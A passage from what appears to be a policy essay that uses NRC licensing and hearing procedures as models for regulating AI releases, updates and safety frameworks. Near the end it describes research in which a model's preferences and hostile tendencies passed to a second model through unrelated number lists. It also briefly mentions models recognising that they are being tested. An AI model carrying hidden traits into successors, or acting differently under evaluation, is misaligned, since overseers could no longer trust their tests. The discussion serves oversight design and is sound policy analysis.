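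Even a cheap, easy change to a model can therefore make an earlier finding about it wrong. A rule for AI should depend on how the model behaves after a change. The developer could repeat a fixed set of tests after every change and ask for approval if any result worsened by more than a stated amount. The GPT-4o update would have passed many such tests, so the developer should also release changes gradually and keep the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI and xAI both reversed their mistakes long before even the fastest board could have ruled on them.

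#### Amendments that take effect before a hearing

In the summer of 1980 the NRC let the owner of Three Mile Island release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor building without first holding the hearing that objectors had requested. In November, after the gas had been released, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC should have held the hearing first.

Congress responded in 1983 by changing section 189a. A license amendment can now take effect before a hearing if the NRC finds that it involves "no significant hazards consideration". To meet that standard, the amendment must not significantly increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a safety margin. The NRC usually invites comments for 30 days first. Anyone who qualifies can still have a hearing afterwards, and the board can undo the amendment.

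Courts have occasionally rejected the NRC's finding. In a 1986 case brought by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency should have held a hearing before letting Diablo Canyon store used fuel more densely in its pools.

This arrangement would work for most changes to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because a board that later disagreed could order the developer to restore the old version. It would be dangerous for steps that can't be undone, such as the krypton release or the publication of a model's weights. The 1983 test covers how hazardous a change is but not whether anyone can reverse it, and an AI law should cover both.

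#### Petitions after licensing

Under section 2.206, anyone can ask the NRC at any time to change, suspend or revoke a licence, without showing standing. A group of agency staff reviews the petition, and the head of the responsible office decides. The petitioner cannot appeal. The Commission may review the decision on its own initiative, but courts have generally declined to review such decisions because they give agencies wide discretion over when to enforce their rules.

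Petitions rarely succeed. The NRC's inspector general found in 2017 that none of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led the agency to issue an order, and warned that this could damage public confidence in the process. Counting orders understates what petitions achieve, since a company may fix a fault before the NRC acts. In 1995 the engineer George Galatis and a local group used a petition to report that the operator of the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut had been moving fuel in ways its licence did not allow. The investigation that followed helped expose much wider problems, and by the following spring all three reactors at the site were shut down. However, Galatis had the advantages of inside knowledge and press coverage.

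A petition like the one in section 2.206 would suit AI because so much evidence about a model appears only after release. An AI regulator should add two protections that section 2.206 lacks. The regulator should have to answer within 30 days, and a petitioner with significant new evidence should be able to take a refusal to a board.

### Fewer hearings, better timed

These arrangements reduce the number of hearings, but a regulator would still have to decide what the remaining ones should cover. It could hold them on general plans, unusual risks, or models already in use.

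#### Hearings on a framework or a class of models

A developer's safety framework changes far less often than its models. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the next major version 16 months later, in April 2025. A 262-day hearing on the framework would fit within that interval. Challengers could argue that the capability thresholds were too high, or dispute what the developer should do when a model recognises that it is being tested. For each new model, the only remaining question would be whether the developer had followed the approved framework.

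The board could also approve a class of models, such as those that fall below a certain level of biological skill and run only on the developer's servers with specified filters. This would work much like approving a standard reactor design, and start-ups could use the approval without paying for their own hearing.

A developer might apply a good framework badly or put a model in the wrong class, and a hearing on the framework itself would catch neither mistake. The model might also pose a danger that the framework did not cover. A later ruling against the framework could require the developer to retest every model released under it and restrict those it still controlled, but could do little about weights already published.

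Developers must also not be able to change an approved framework on their own. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a change to an approved framework would require an amendment, and outsiders would have a chance to object.

#### Hearings only for new or disputed risks

Britain's nuclear reforms of 2026 reserve hearings for risks that are novel or disputed. The NRC's narrower role for its advisory committee follows a similar idea. An AI regulator that did the same could let most routine releases through and focus on the few that raise new questions.

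Every new model is novel in some respect, so the law would have to list what triggers a hearing. Reasonable triggers include a model crossing a capability threshold for the first time, a developer dropping a safeguard that its earlier safety case relied on, and an embedded evaluator disagreeing with the developer's conclusion. An accredited challenger could also trigger a hearing by filing an admissible contention. Without the accreditation and admissibility requirements, anyone could force a hearing just by disputing a risk.

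The danger is that nobody notices what is new about a model. Edison thought of its steam generators as replacements, and a developer could just as sincerely describe a model as a routine update. The regulator or the evaluators should therefore decide whether a model is new enough to need a hearing. A model that the trigger misses goes into use without one, and outsiders can act only once they have seen enough of it to file a petition. A board could still restrict a hosted model at that point, but anyone the model had already helped to do harm would keep what they had learned.

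#### Hearings after release

The last possibility is to allow the release and hold the hearing while people use the model. This causes the least delay and gives the board the best evidence, because users and outside researchers can test the model. The board could examine real incidents instead of tests in simulated offices.

When a hearing follows a model's release, everyone bears the risk until the ruling, which would take two months on the 61-day schedule and nearly nine on the NRC's Standard track. The ruling could stop ongoing harm, such as a model giving bad medical advice, but it could not take back stolen data or a recipe for a virus. Hearings after release therefore suit harms that build up slowly and that a developer can stop by changing the service. The hearing has to come before release if one failure could be catastrophic or if the developer plans to publish the weights.

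Switching a model off may also not remove its influence on later models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too, although nothing in the lists referred to them. Hostile tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect depended on both models starting from the same point, as versions from one developer often do.

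If a developer uses a model internally to write code and training data for its successor, the successor could inherit the model's faults even if the developer loses a hearing about the first model. The board could address those faults in a later ruling only if the developer had recorded which models produced its training data and the board could order tests on every model descended from the one it had stopped.
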